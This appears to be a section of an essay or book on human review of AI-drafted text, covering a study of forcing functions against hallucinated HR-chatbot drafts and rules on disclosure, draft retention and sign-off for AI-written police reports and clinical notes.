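A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a routine and makes a person think before accepting an answer. Buçinca and colleagues found that such steps, including making people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, but people rated the most effective steps lowest.

Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, tried the idea on written text. They asked 34 employees of a large company to answer eight questions that staff might ask human resources, on topics such as parental leave and travel. The answers were meant to be training data for a chatbot. For each question, participants had a company document, averaging 555 words, and an AI draft to edit. Four of the eight drafts contained hallucinations.

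The researchers assigned each participant one of three steps and used it in half of the tasks:

- **Formulate:** participants wrote their own answer before they saw the draft.
- **Read First:** participants read the document before they saw the rest of the task.
- **Highlight:** coloured marks showed which sentences in the document were closest in meaning to the draft.

Hallucinations lowered the average quality score from 5.77 to 4.34 on a set of six yes-or-no questions, and none of the steps measurably reduced this drop. The same four questions always came with a hallucinated draft and may have been harder, which could explain part of the drop. One of them had no answer in the document, so the right reply was to refer the employee to a manager.

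The null result is weak evidence that forcing functions don't work, because participants had little overreliance to correct. They used text from 92% of the accurate drafts but only 13% of the hallucinated ones, or about 18 uses of false text in 136 tasks. For each of the three steps, that is roughly three uses with the step on and three with it off. A step could have prevented half the uses of false text without producing a detectable difference. Everyone had also been told to check the draft against the document, which was short enough to read in a few minutes.

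Read First comes close to testing whether reading the source before the draft prevents errors, which the recordings by Liu, Zhou and colleagues did not settle. The question remains open because there were so few errors to prevent.

One draft wrongly said that an employee could use the corporate credit card to book a hotel for a personal trip. A participant kept that sentence and added the correct rule, that such bookings go on a personal card, so the reply contradicted itself. Adding a true sentence feels like a correction, even though the false one is still in the record. Several of the physicians in Biro's simulation also edited a draft but left its error in.

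Forming an opinion first did not always help either. One participant in the Formulate group initially wrote that they did not have the information. After seeing the draft, they replaced that answer with a version of the draft's false claim that a retired employee who took a new job had to sign up for the new employer's benefits.

Requiring extra effort may also lead people to use more AI text once the requirement is removed. When their step was switched off, people in the Formulate group used AI text in 61% of tasks, compared with 42% in the Highlight group. The difference was not statistically significant, but Ashktorab and colleagues suspect that people were making up for the extra work. They recommend requiring such steps only when the AI's confidence is low, which would save effort but miss errors made when its confidence is high.

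### What the rules require

Lawmakers and regulators have relied mainly on disclosure and sign-off. California's SB 524 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers software that drafts a police report from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, according to *SB 524*, a summary by the law firm Aleshire & Wynder. The final report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign it. The disclosure also names the program, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

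The police agency must keep the first draft, which the analysis defines as the narrative produced solely by AI, for as long as it keeps the final report. Another law firm, Liebert Cassidy Whitmore, interprets this as a duty to keep every draft (*SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports*). The difference matters for Axon's software, which can store the original draft but not the edited versions. An audit trail must also identify who used the AI, who edited the report and what footage the software used. The AI draft does not count as the officer's statement, so an error the officer deletes should not become part of the officer's account.

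The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires police agencies to have a policy on generative AI. A report written wholly or partly with AI must contain a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they have reviewed it for accuracy. The law does not require anyone to keep the draft.

Rule 11, the signature rule in American federal courts, predates chatbots and applies whatever tool produced the text. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have treated invented citations as a professional's failure to verify them, not as an excusable software fault.

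Under Ontario's guidelines, doctors were supposed to review AI-drafted notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that vendors build in a mandatory confirmation. Supply Ontario agreed, but promised only to work with vendors on "the feasibility of including mandatory confirmation of notes review" in future purchases, which leaves out the products it has already approved. Supply Ontario also rejected the auditor's proposal to give accuracy, security and bias more weight in scoring bids, though it accepted minimum scores.

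NHS England requires clinicians to check every note, and its April 2025 guidance also sets conditions for the software. The Auditor General reports that NHS England tells NHS organisations to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices and requires vendors to meet clinical requirements on accuracy. These conditions are meant to reduce errors in drafts, while the checks are meant to catch more of the errors that remain.

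No one appears to have published a measurement of how any of these rules has affected errors in final records. California's rule at least preserves the AI draft, which an agency needs to calculate a detection rate. In Utah, an agency could meet every requirement and still have no draft to compare with the final record.

Disclosure could help by alerting later readers to AI use, which the supervisors in Adams's experiment could not detect. A prosecutor who sees the notice might watch the footage before filing charges. In the California State Senate press release, Kate Chatfield of the state's public defenders' association argues that police narratives too often become "the default truth". But if most reports eventually carry the notice, it will become another general warning, and prosecutors will have little reason to check one report more carefully than the next.

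### What a signature can change

A signature makes one identifiable person responsible for the text, usually the person best placed to know what happened. It lets a court or regulator penalise a signer who never read the draft, and the prospect of a penalty may make others more careful. A doctor who has attested to reviewing a note also can't later use the excuse that the software filed it.

An attestation mainly affects whether people review a draft at all. Suppose doctors review 70% of their drafts and catch 40% of the errors in those they review, so *c* is 28%. If a compulsory attestation led them to review every draft with the same care, *c* would rise to 40%. That would be a large improvement, but 60% of the errors would still reach the record, in notes that someone had signed as checked.

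The improvement could also be much smaller. A doctor who skips the review can still tick the box, and one who now reviews only because the software requires it may rush. Aarons signed his brief without checking it. Rollo's case is perhaps more worrying for a rule that depends on signatures, because his firm had both a review policy and trained staff.

A signature can make an error worse for the person who signs. In the memo quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, King County prosecutors wrote that they did not want officers "certifying false police reports", which defence lawyers could later use against them. The signature can help a defendant by making the error usable in court, but only if someone finds the error.

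The Federation proposes training officers to edit AI text, starting with how the tools work and the kinds of mistakes they make. It also suggests planting realistic errors and recording who misses them. If only a few officers repeatedly miss them, those officers may need more training, but if most do, the department probably has a problem with its software or procedures that requiring more signatures won't fix.
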